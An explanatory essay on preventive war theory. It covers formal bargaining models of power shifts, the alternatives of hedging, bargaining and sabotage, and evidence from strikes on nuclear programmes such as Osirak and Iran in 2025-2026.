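# Preventive War Theory and When Hedging Makes an Attack Unnecessary

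## What preventive war is, and what a declining state can do instead

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker relative to a rival if it waits. The rival need not be planning an attack, and it usually has good reason to keep the peace while it is still growing stronger. The declining state has to decide whether to attack while it is still strong or spend on making its later weakness bearable.

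A state that relies on nuclear weapons for its security might keep some missiles in silos, some on trucks and some in submarines, so that no enemy today could destroy them all at once. Strategists call the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike a second-strike capability. Now suppose a rival begins work on a technology, perhaps a combination of new sensors and artificial intelligence, that might be able to find the trucks and submarines in ten years. If it works, the rival could threaten a disarming strike, meaning a first strike meant to destroy or disable all of an opponent's means of nuclear retaliation, and could extract concessions without firing. The state could launch a preventive attack by bombing the laboratories and factories now, while the rival still has to fear its missiles. Or it could hedge, which means taking costly measures that limit what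 a power shift can do to the declining state without attacking the rival. Here it could buy more submarines and decoys, move its trucks more often, and build command links that would keep working after an attack. A government cannot know whether it needs to attack until it has worked out what the hedge would cost.

### Prevention and preemption

Jack Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), defines prevention as a state's strategy of using military force to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power between itself and another state. Power here means roughly what each side could expect to gain by fighting. A power shift is a change in that expectation over time, with the declining state expecting to lose and the rising state expecting to gain. Levy argued in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) that even a state growing in absolute terms may have a motive to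 attack if its adversary is growing faster. The adversary doesn't have to overtake it. A limited shift can be enough if it carries the adversary across an important military threshold, and acquiring nuclear weapons is the clearest case.

Some scholars define preventive war more broadly. Jonathan Renshon, for example, includes wars fought to prevent a loss of status or prestige. Levy objects that this puts too many different causes under one name. The narrow definition also suits a comparison with hedging, because building more submarines would not predictably help a state that is losing prestige.

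A state attacks preemptively when it would rather avoid war but believes the other side will strike within days and wants to strike first. In a preventive attack, the state does want a war, or at least a strike, soon, to avoid the risk of a worse war later. Levy counts Israel's destruction of Egyptian aircraft on their airfields in June 1967 as preemptive, since it came when Arab armies were gathering on Israel's borders. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq had no bomb yet and was not about to attack.

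Governments have an interest in presenting preventive wars as preemptive. Most international lawyers regard a preventive war without United Nations approval as illegal, and a claim to have forestalled an imminent attack is easier to defend. The Bush administration presented the invasion of Iraq in 2003 as preemptive, and Israeli officials used the same word for their attack on Iran in June 2025, although its purpose was to keep Iran from building nuclear weapons. A state can also try to make the other side move first. German leaders in 1914 wanted to block the growth of Russian power, but they insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, partly to persuade their own Social Democrats that the war was defensive.

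Preventive and preemptive motives also mix within a single crisis. Stephen Van Evera writes in *Causes of War* (1999) that Russia's leaders hurried to mobilise in 1914 partly because they knew Germany was considering a preventive war against them. Germany's fear of decline thus produced a Russian fear of imminent attack. On his account, even the Israeli attack of 1967 was partly preventive, since Israeli officers reckoned that each day they waited while the Arab armies assembled would add two hundred Israeli casualties if war came.

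Van Evera separates preemptive from preventive war by asking who wants the war now. With a first-move advantage, both sides gain by striking first, whereas a power shift gives only the declining state a reason for early war. Levy had already rejected this test in 1987, because two states can each believe that time favours the other. France and Prussia may have done so in 1870, when the French feared a rising Prussia and the Prussians worried about French army reforms. Levy seems right, though in such cases at least one side has usually misread the trend or is measuring a different kind of power. Van Evera's practical reason for keeping the terms apart still holds. Better warning of an attack lowers the risk of preemptive war but does not stop a power shift. In the nuclear case, satellites that detect missile launches would reassure the worried state about an immediate attack, but would not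 protect its submarines from a technology that arrives in ten years.

### Windows and promises

Since the 1970s, strategists have used "window" to mean a period in which a state's relative strength is about to fall or is already falling. A window of opportunity, in Van Evera's terms, is a fading chance to take the offensive. A window of vulnerability is a period of growing defensive weakness, when a state is, or believes it is, unusually open to attack or coercion. The nuclear-armed state in the example faces both, because it can strike the rival's laboratories now and its own missiles may be exposed later. An attack would exploit the opportunity, whereas a hedge aims to reduce the vulnerability. If the hedge reduces it enough, the state has less reason to mind that the opportunity is passing.

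Windows differ in length. In 1914 Russia's planned military build-up gave German leaders about three years before the balance turned against them. Once mobilisation began, Germany's greater speed would give it an advantage for only a few weeks. A state can raise troops or look for allies in three years, but not in a few weeks.

James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that citing "preventive considerations" is not by itself a coherent explanation of war. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should be some division of whatever is in dispute that both states prefer to fighting. A rising state that wants peace while it grows should be willing to offer a generous one.

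The commitment problem is that the rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, so the declining state may not believe what it promises today. Suppose the rival in the nuclear example offers a treaty never to use its new technology for coercion, and means it. Both sides can see when they sign that in ten years a different government may hold office and the worried state will have lost the means to punish a breach. Van Evera points to Japan in 1941, whose leaders doubted the value of any agreement with the United States because they expected the Americans to break it once Japan had weakened. War becomes tempting when the declining state stands to lose more by waiting than the rising state can hand over now.

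A hedge can ease this problem, which neither sincerity nor skilful diplomacy solves on its own. If the rival's future forces could not find the submarines, its promise not to attack them would matter much less, and the two states could settle other disputes without settling that one first.

### From Thucydides to Copeland

The idea of preventive war goes back at least to Thucydides, who traced the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BCE to the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. A. J. P. Taylor concluded that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. If he was right, calling a war preventive does little to explain why it began when it did, since leaders also feared rising rivals through long stretches of peace.

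Political scientists took up that difficulty in the 1980s. Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) treated preventive war as one of several courses open to a leading power in decline. According to Van Evera's summary of Gilpin in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, a set of course notes, rising states come to think that greater power entitles them to higher status and a wider sphere of influence, so the pressure does not come from the declining state alone. In 1984 Richard Ned Lebow questioned whether states take opportunities to attack, in an article titled "Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?" Levy thought Lebow's cases were more relevant to states that enjoyed a favourable balance at a given moment than to states afraid of losing one. A state that passes up a good chance to attack because it sees no need might act differently if it expected never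 to have another.

In his 1987 article, Levy shifted the argument from preventive wars to preventive motives. He treated the motive as a link between a changing balance of power and the outbreak of war, and as one cause among others. He proposed that its strength depends on what leaders expect: how fast their military position will decline, how inferior they will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely they are to win one now with acceptable losses. It also depends on leaders' willingness to take risks and their domestic troubles. In 2011 he added that he could think of no historical case in which the preventive motive alone had been enough to cause war.

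All of these expectations are perceptions, so leaders can miss a real shift or imagine a false one. For example, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and that their complacency may reduce the risk of preventive war, even if it does harm in other ways.

Van Evera worried more about the opposite mistake. In his notes for students he quotes Bismarck, who compared preventive war to committing suicide from fear of death. By Van Evera's count, nine major wars since 1756 arguably grew out of windows or false perceptions of them, and he found preventive motives in most of the wars he surveyed. But a survey of wars cannot show how often leaders had the motive and stayed at peace. His finding that real windows are rare and imagined ones are common is more useful to a government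 facing the choice.

Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) combined these strands into what Levy regards as a more fully integrated theory. Copeland emphasized decline that leaders see as both deep and inevitable. He also expected a power shift to be more dangerous when two states are much stronger than the rest than when there are several great powers. With several, the declining state has a better chance of finding allies, and a war with one rival would leave it exposed to the others. The distinction between depth and inevitability matters for hedging, because submarines that the rival cannot find make the decline less deep even if the rival's growth remains just as inevitable.

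### The choices

States have often let a rival grow without attacking it. Britain did not fight the United States at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union or China from acquiring nuclear weapons. Randall Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) starts from the observation that power shifts have only sometimes led to war, and argues that no democracy has ever started a preventive war. Levy thinks this claim is too strong, though he finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained. A state that fears decline has a reason to consider war, but whether it goes to war depends on what else it can do.

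Israel's decision in 1956 illustrates this. Egypt had bought a large quantity of arms from Czechoslovakia the year before, and Israeli leaders believed that a second round of war was coming anyway. According to Levy, they had a stronger incentive to strike first because they had failed to obtain arms from France or the United States to offset the purchase. In the mid-1930s, by contrast, British leaders chose appeasement over war to gain time, which helps only if a state can use it. Their expectation that Germany's advantage would be temporary was critical to this choice.

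A declining state has five broad courses open to it:

- Accept the decline, and give up claims that its weaker position will no longer support.
- Hedge, by protecting its forces, building new ones, finding allies or reviving its economy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a hedge for the United States against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They would invest in resilience and in ways to counter AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down.
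- Bargain for limits on the shift, or for assurances about how the rival will use its strength. The offer can come from the rising side: *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States might show that it would not threaten its adversaries' existence even if AI gave it the means.
- Sabotage the rival's programme by covert or limited means. Under the scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* examines, states would disable a rival's AI project before it could give that rival a monopoly of power.
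- Attack, with anything from a single air raid to a full-scale war.

The boundaries are loose. A state can hedge while it bargains, and sabotage can provoke the open war it was supposed to avoid.

In an invented example, two states dispute a prize worth 1 per period to whoever holds it. The declining state values each period at 0.9 times the one before (its discount factor), so holding the whole prize forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to it today. If it attacks now, it has a 0.6 chance of winning and keeping everything and a 0.4 chance of ending with nothing, and it loses 2 from the fighting either way. Attacking is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4, the same as a guaranteed 0.4 of the prize in every period. If any other option on the list is worth more than 4 after subtracting what it takes to carry out, the state does better not to attack, however far its power falls.

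The alternatives to preventive war differ a good deal in what they can secure. Levy suspected that great powers hesitate to rest their long-term safety on allies, because alliances tend to be transient and are too exposed to domestic politics. He also noted that alliances address only the symptoms of a future threat, while an attack offers some hope of removing its source. Economic renewal comes closer to addressing the source of the decline, but it takes a long time, so it suits a state whose immediate military danger is modest. A rapid power shift leaves less time to renew the economy, rearm, find allies or reach an accommodation, so a state that might have had several alternatives to war over twenty years may have very few over three.

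## Judging whether a power shift is large and fast enough to make war tempting

A rival can sometimes buy off a declining state if it has enough to offer. Fearon showed why it usually should do so. In his example, two states are dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each. Any split that gives each state more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting, and such splits exist because war would waste $40.

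The same reasoning applies to the prize worth 1 per period, as long as the balance of power does not change. The prize is worth 10 in total, and an attack is worth 4 to the declining state. If the rival would also lose 2 by fighting, its 0.4 chance of winning makes war worth 2 to it. Peace therefore leaves the two sides 4 more to share than war does. Any division that gives the declining state between 0.4 and 0.8 of the prize in every period is better for both sides than war.

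A power shift can leave no credible bargain that both states prefer to war, even though war is as wasteful as before. Because of the commitment problem, the rising state can credibly offer at most everything in dispute today, plus whatever it would still have reason to concede once it is stronger. If the declining state values that less than an attack, no offer will prevent war.

### Deriving the test

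In Fearon's model, the rising state makes a demand in each period, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize permanently. Because the rising state sets the terms, it will later concede only enough to keep the declining state from fighting. From the next period on, the declining state can therefore expect only what a war would be worth to it then.

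Let p be the declining state's chance of winning now, D the drop in that chance over one period, d the discount factor, and w the one-time loss from fighting.

- War now is worth p/(1 − d) − w.
- War in the next period will be worth (p − D)/(1 − d) − w, so this is also what peace will be worth by then.
- If the rival concedes the whole prize today, waiting is worth 1 + d[(p − D)/(1 − d) − w].

The declining state prefers war if the first amount is larger than the third. Collecting the terms gives the test:

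dD/(1 − d) > 1 − p + (1 − d)w

The left side is the present value of the declining state's lost chances of winning. On the right, 1 − p is the amount by which a total concession this period exceeds the share the declining state would expect from its odds of winning. The last term is what the declining state saves by delaying the cost of a war for one period.

With p = 0.6, d = 0.9 and w = 2, the right side is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and the left side is 9D, so the threshold is a fall of about 0.067 in the chance of winning in one period. Suppose the chance drops by 0.2, from 0.6 to 0.4. War in the next period would be worth 2, so waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, while attacking now is worth 4. For waiting to match attacking, the rival would have to hand over 2.2 this period, but the whole prize is worth only 1.

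Neither state in this model is mistaken about the other's strength or intentions. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion. His example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had then conquered Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had considerable leverage over the United States, which relied on imported oil. The declining state also has a commitment problem, because it cannot bind itself to fight next period rather than accept worse terms. If it could, the rival could not exploit its weakness, and the declining state would not need to fight now.

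Raising the cost of war, w, does less to prevent it than one might expect. Doubling w to 4 lowers the value of an attack to 2 but raises the threshold only from 0.067 to 0.089, because a costlier war also weakens the declining state's threat to fight later. A state that is very strong today is easier to tempt, because a total concession adds little to what it could expect to win anyway. At p = 0.9, a fall of 0.033 is enough. Patience matters more than either cost or current strength. With a discount factor of 0.8, a fall of 0.2 would leave the state indifferent between attacking and waiting.

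### Why speed matters

If the same fall of 0.2 happens in four steps of 0.05, each step is below the threshold, which rises slightly as the state weakens. The rival can therefore keep the peace in every period.

| Period | Chance of winning | Value of war now | Value of waiting if the rival concedes everything this period | Share the rival must concede |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 4.15 | 0.85 |
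| 2 | 0.55 | 3.5 | 3.70 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 3.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 2.5 | 2.80 | 0.70 |
| 5 onwards | 0.40 | 2.0 | 2.80 | 0.20 |

The declining state ends up just as weak as it would have been after a sudden drop, but its rival has four periods instead of one in which to make concessions to prevent an attack. Those concessions are large, and they stop once the shift is over. They bring the declining state's total to exactly 4, the same as it would get by attacking, and the rival keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting.

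A real government might not concede 85 per cent of a prize to a state it will soon outmatch. Fearon notes that nationalism has made it much harder for leaders to trade territory than it was for eighteenth-century princes. If domestic politics stopped the rival from conceding more than 0.7 of the prize in any period, the first threshold would fall to 0.033, and even steps of 0.05 would lead to war. The test as written is therefore biased toward predicting peace, because it assumes the rival can concede the whole prize at once.

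For the same reason, ordinary economic growth will seldom pass it. An economy that grows a few percentage points faster than its neighbour's is unlikely to change the odds of a war by 0.067 in a year, whereas a first nuclear weapon might. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a short account in Political Violence at Glance of work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, discusses which shifts are large and rapid enough to create a serious danger of war. It contrasts the growth of Japan and Germany in the 1980s with an Iranian decision to build nuclear weapons.

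### Powell's general condition

Fearon's test assumes that the rising state will drive the hardest possible bargain once it is stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, set out a condition under which bargaining must fail even if the rising state leaves the declining state all of the later gains from peace. War follows, he found, when the power shift in a single period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side has received as much as it could secure by fighting. Write B for the value of the whole prize over time, F for what the declining state could secure by fighting now, and R₀ and R₁ for what the rising state could secure now and in the next period. The condition is then:

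dR₁ − R₀ > B − (R₀ + F)

If we again assume that war would cost the rival 2 as well, B is 10, F is 4 and R₀ is 2, so the surplus is 4. If the declining state's chances of winning then fall by 0.2, R₁ is 4 and the left side is 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6, well below the surplus. So a drop that leads to war under Fearon's assumptions may not do so under Powell's, where the chances would have to fall by more than about 0.47 in one period.

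For shifts between 0.067 and 0.47, whether war is tempting depends on how much bargaining power the declining state will keep. That state can reasonably expect better terms than Fearon's model gives it if its rival will still need its trade or its help against someone else. Otherwise, 0.067 is the safer threshold.

Powell used the condition to show that several seemingly different routes to war have the same cause. For example, when striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first. That is a sudden shift in power, so preemptive and preventive war are more closely related than their definitions suggest.

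Krainin (2015) found that a relatively slow but persistent shift can also cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. Suppose, in the running example, that the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to zero in two steps of 0.3. Neither step is large enough to meet Powell's one-period condition. But even if the rival conceded the whole prize for two periods, and after that kept only what it could secure by fighting, the declining state would receive 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52, so it would do better to attack at the start. A government that checks only next year's shift can therefore miss a decline too large for any series of concessions to make up for.

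### What the test takes for granted

The figure of 4 for an attack assumes that victory settles the dispute forever. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected that the standard theory does not explain how fighting resolves the commitment problem. If the defeated rival survives and starts to grow again, the winner will face the same choice later. Germany, for example, lost a war in 1918 and was threatening its neighbours again within twenty years. A victory that only delays the rival is worth less than 10, which weakens the case for attacking.

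It also matters whether war does one-off or lasting damage. A one-off loss of 2 looks small to a very patient state, because the prize lasts so far into the future. In Fearon's model, such a state would fight over almost any shift. Powell preferred to assume that war permanently destroys a fraction f of the prize. In his version, a very patient declining state is sure to fight once D(1 − f) exceeds f. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, D must be more than 0.25. Lasting destruction seems the better assumption for any war that might turn nuclear, and it makes patience much less dangerous.

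Both models also assume that a state gives up nothing for peace except the concessions. Powell points out that deterring a rival year after year costs money, and that a state might go to war to end that spending even if the balance of power were steady. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. This is one reason the comparison has to include the cost of a hedge.

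A state is also not a single decision-maker. Powell shows that a faction in office may choose war over a settlement that would be better for its country, if winning would improve its chances of staying in power. A government can therefore want to fight even when the power shift is too small or too slow to make war worthwhile for the country as a whole.

The test also assumes that everyone knows how large the shift will be. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that this makes the theory hard to check against data, because what matters is how strong leaders expect an adversary to become, and most measures record only how strong it is already. Leaders who apply the test to an uncertain shift have to guess the value of D. Better information can also make them more willing to fight. In Powell's reading of the 1930s, this happened to Britain as it learned that no concession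 it could accept would satisfy Hitler.

### Bargaining over the shift itself

So far the two states have bargained only over the prize, and the shift in power has been outside their control. Fearon noted that a rising state may have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, since doing so could save it from attack. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) formalizes this idea. In its model, each offer divides both the territory and the military resources that will determine the odds of a war in the next period. With this addition, war never occurs in the model, however large or rapid the expected shift would have been.

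The rival in the example would have good reason to accept such a deal. If it grows at full speed and provokes an attack, its expected payoff is 2. If it concedes the whole prize today and limits its growth so that the declining state's chance of winning falls by only 0.067 in the next period, the declining state no longer gains by attacking, and the rival's expected payoff is 6. The declining state would not have to rely on the rival's goodwill, as it would with a promise to behave well later, because the weapons would already be scrapped.

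Chadefaux gives several examples of states that seem to have done this. The United States' fleet was on course to overtake Britain's, but under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 it agreed to limits that meant destroying fifteen existing ships and eleven unfinished ones. Russian victories over Turkey after 1769 alarmed Austria, and the first partition of Poland compensated Austria with Polish territory. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 put French and German production of coal and steel, both essential to war, under a common authority that could watch for a build-up without holding back Germany's growth.

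These cases support the argument less firmly than the model does. Britain and the United States might well have avoided war in the 1920s without a treaty, and the founders of the coal and steel community had economic aims too. Chadefaux replies that states probably bargain over power more often than the visible record shows, because a government that expects its growth to provoke a war may quietly hold back. This is plausible but hard to check, since such restraint leaves no agreement behind.

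Chadefaux acknowledges that domestic politics can make it hard for a state to limit its own power. The Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi was the target of an assassination attempt in 1930 after he signed a further naval agreement that many on the right considered a betrayal. A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour also becomes weaker against all the others, and it may prefer to fight the first. When the source of power is also a source of wealth, restraint means giving up a lot of wealth. Chadefaux suggests that China might not be willing to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. In that situation, war can also result if the rising state cares mostly about the present and refuses the large early concessions that a more patient rival needs.

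Another obstacle is that a state cannot hand back knowledge, experience or military skill. Chadefaux thinks this is less serious than it looks, because these win wars only in combination with material strength. A state that cannot unlearn how to build good ships can still agree to build fewer of them. His argument works for fleets and armies, but it is weaker for a technology whose power comes mostly from knowledge and whose equipment is cheap or quick to replace, since a state could then reverse its concession almost as soon as the danger of attack had passed.

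A first nuclear weapon is also hard to bargain over because it cannot be divided. The rising state can give it up, which may leave it exposed, or keep it, which the declining state may not tolerate. Powell argues that the two sides could in principle still bargain over something indivisible by holding a lottery with the same odds as the war, which would spare them the losses from fighting. But nothing would force the loser to accept the result, and a rising state that lost could resume building the weapon.

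## Estimating what an attack would achieve and how long the effect would last

A state can also rebuild a weapon that an enemy has destroyed, so an attack may be worth less than the 4 in the running example. Most states that consider a preventive attack are considering a limited strike, such as an air raid on a reactor or a laboratory, rather than a war for the whole prize. The raid may miss, or it may hit and set the rival back by only a few years, and the rival may retaliate in either case.

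### The value of delay

Suppose the rival's new technology will let it take 0.4 of the prize in every period, starting with the next one. For the declining state this is a loss of 4 when it begins. An attack that postpones the loss by T periods lets the state keep that 0.4 for T periods longer, after which the loss arrives anyway. Let s be the chance that the attack works, L the loss, n the number of periods until it falls due, and d the discount factor. Then:

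value of the attack = s × dⁿL × (1 − dᵀ)

The term dⁿL is the loss discounted to today, and 1 − dᵀ is the fraction of it that the delay removes. With a 50 per cent chance of success and d = 0.9, a permanent halt is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 = 1.8. A two-period delay is worth 1.8 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.34, less than a fifth as much.

| Length of delay | Value if the attack has a 50% chance of working | Value if it is certain to work |
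| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 periods | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 4 periods | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| 8 periods | 1.03 | 2.05 |
| 16 periods | 1.47 | 2.93 |
| Permanent | 1.80 | 3.60 |

The state bears the losses from an attack whether or not it works. Suppose the raid itself brings a loss of 0.6 and has a one-in-five chance of starting a war that would bring a further loss of 2. The expected loss is then 1. If the raid has an even chance of success, it is worthwhile only if the delay lasts about eight periods. If success were certain, a delay of about four periods would be enough. If the chance of success is below about 0.28, even a permanent halt would not justify the attack.

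A government that expects a raid only to delay its rival may plan to repeat it whenever the rival rebuilds. If each raid is certain to work, costs 1 and gives two periods of delay, repeating it forever costs 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3 in present value, which is more than the 3.6 loss it would avoid. With four periods between raids, the total falls to 2.9 and the policy is worthwhile. But a single raid that is certain to work also becomes worthwhile at about four periods, so repetition does not justify a raid that would not be worth making once.

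The chance of success and the cost also change from one raid to the next. Later raids may cost less if the first has wrecked the target's air defences, but the target also learns from being attacked. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis on the 1981 raid, concludes that the raid brought Israel a one-time benefit and that later strikes would achieve less against dispersed and hardened sites. In the running example, if dispersal cut the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.25, no delay, however long, would justify a cost of 1.

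Delay is worth more than the formula implies if the state can use the time, for instance to finish a hedge, and less if the loss might never have come even without an attack. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, lists this second possibility among the considerations against striking, because with time a hostile regime may fall, or outside powers may persuade it to give up its programme, as Libya did.

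An attack can also make the loss more likely. Suppose the rival, if left alone, has an even chance of ever finishing its technology, so the expected loss is 1.8. A raid sets it back five periods but convinces its leaders that they need the technology, which raises the chance that they finish it to 0.9. The expected loss is now 0.9 × 0.59 × 3.6 = 1.9. Although the raid caused the planned delay, the attacker is slightly worse off, even before counting the resources it used in the raid.

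### What past attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Most of the evidence on limited preventive attacks comes from nuclear programmes. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers all the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. In its statistical analysis, attacks and plans for attacks were more likely when the two states had fought before, when the state with the programme was highly autocratic, and when the two had divergent foreign policy interests. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

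The finding about retaliation needs qualification. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the United States held back from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. Governments may accept serious consequences but still balk at very severe ones.

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars already under way. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, found only two in peacetime, both by Israel: against Iraq in 1981 and against Syria in 2007. Each country had one main facility and was not close to a bomb. Because these were unusually easy targets, the two raids are weak evidence of how likely an attack on a large, dispersed programme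 is to succeed.

Wartime attacks have had more mixed results. In 1942, British commandos failed to destroy a heavy water plant in occupied Norway that the Allies saw as the main bottleneck in Germany's nuclear programme. Hundreds of bombs in November 1943 set the plant's production back by only a few months, and in 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry Germany was using to move the heavy water out. Iranian aircraft did only minor damage to Iraq's reactor in 1980. In the Gulf War of 1991, many American bombs missed their targets at Iraqi nuclear sites, and some facilities escaped because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. But a cruise missile attack on a single Iraqi enrichment plant in 1993 significantly curtailed one of Iraq's methods of enriching uranium.

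### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-supplied reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel had no casualties. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to fifteen years.

Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* argues that the attack did not substantially delay Iraq's pursuit of a bomb, because the reactor was a poor route to one. A weapon needs at least 5 kilograms of plutonium. The Central Intelligence Agency thought the reactor might produce 1 kilogram a year, while the Israelis thought 8. The US Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed ten to thirty years to make enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it had evaded every inspection. Evasion would have been difficult, because Iraq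 would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times while French technicians worked on the site. France could also have stopped supplying fuel.

Reiter thinks Jeremy Tamsett has made the best case that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Tamsett argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, which proved very hard, and that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraqi scientists had not solved the problems of designing a weapon by then either, so Iraq would probably have had no bomb in 1991 even without the raid. Meanwhile, Iraq had expanded the programme from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, and had made it secret. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

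Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on new Iraqi sources and found some truth in both accounts. The attack set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, quotes her as describing Iraq's effort before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized".

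Her account seems the most convincing, since it explains both why Iraq tried harder after 1981 and why it took so long. She may go a little too far in saying that Iraq had no weapons programme to begin with. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a bomb, though the claim relies on the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whose reliability others have questioned.

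Israel was also lucky that Iraq was already at war with Iran in 1981, and that Saddam's 1990 invasion of Kuwait led to the Gulf War and the inspections that ended his nuclear programme. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* treats the raid as an example of what Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which an attack succeeds operationally but weakens the attacker's security in the long run.

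How long a delay lasts depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer argues that a state with only a reactor and some research may find the cost of starting again unacceptable, or fail to find a foreign supplier. A state that has mastered the whole process of making nuclear fuel can rebuild faster, and its elites have a greater stake in doing so. Attacking such a state may even lead it to build a bomb sooner. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly. If she is right, attacks work best when the threat is still distant, but that is also when a government is least able to tell whether it needs to attack.

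### Iran since June 2025

Iran's nuclear program was well beyond the early stage. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps gave reasons to doubt that bombing would work there: Iran had spread its facilities over several sites, it might have secret ones, and it had the skilled people to rebuild quickly. They also thought an attack was less likely than news coverage implied.

In June 2025 Israel, joined by the United States, fought a twelve-day war against Iran. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, citing anonymous sources, reports that US intelligence agencies believed before the war that Iran could produce a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards raised the estimate to nine months to a year. By those estimates, the attack added about six months. If a period in the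 running example is a year, a raid certain to cause that half-period delay would be worth only 0.18.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. After two months of this second war, the estimate had not changed, partly because the new campaign concentrated on conventional military targets. Iran was also still believed to have its stockpile of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which would need little further enrichment to reach weapons grade and would then be enough for about ten bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, believed that about half of the stockpile had been in tunnels at Isfahan, but could not check.

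American officials have described the results very differently. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told Congress in written testimony that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* reports that the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, supported her second claim in late October 2026, when he told the Security Council that the agency had seen no repair or reconstruction at any of the damaged facilities since June 2025.

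These statements are compatible with the intelligence estimate. The estimate of six months is for the extra time Iran would need if it decided to build a bomb, whereas Grossi was describing what Iran had done at the known sites. Judged by activity at those sites, the delay had already lasted more than a year, and Fuhrmann and Kreps's expectation that Iran could rebuild quickly looks too pessimistic about the strikes. But Iran could also be holding back because it expects any new plant to be bombed, or it could be working somewhere else.

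Nobody outside Iran can rule out the last possibility. WSOC-TV's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* says that the day before the second war, the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels and activity of unknown purpose at two bombed enrichment sites. In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency also did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it had never inspected. Iran said inspections could not restart while the United States threatened more attacks, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Because of the strikes, the attackers have lost much of their knowledge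 of the programme, which lowers the chance that another strike would succeed.

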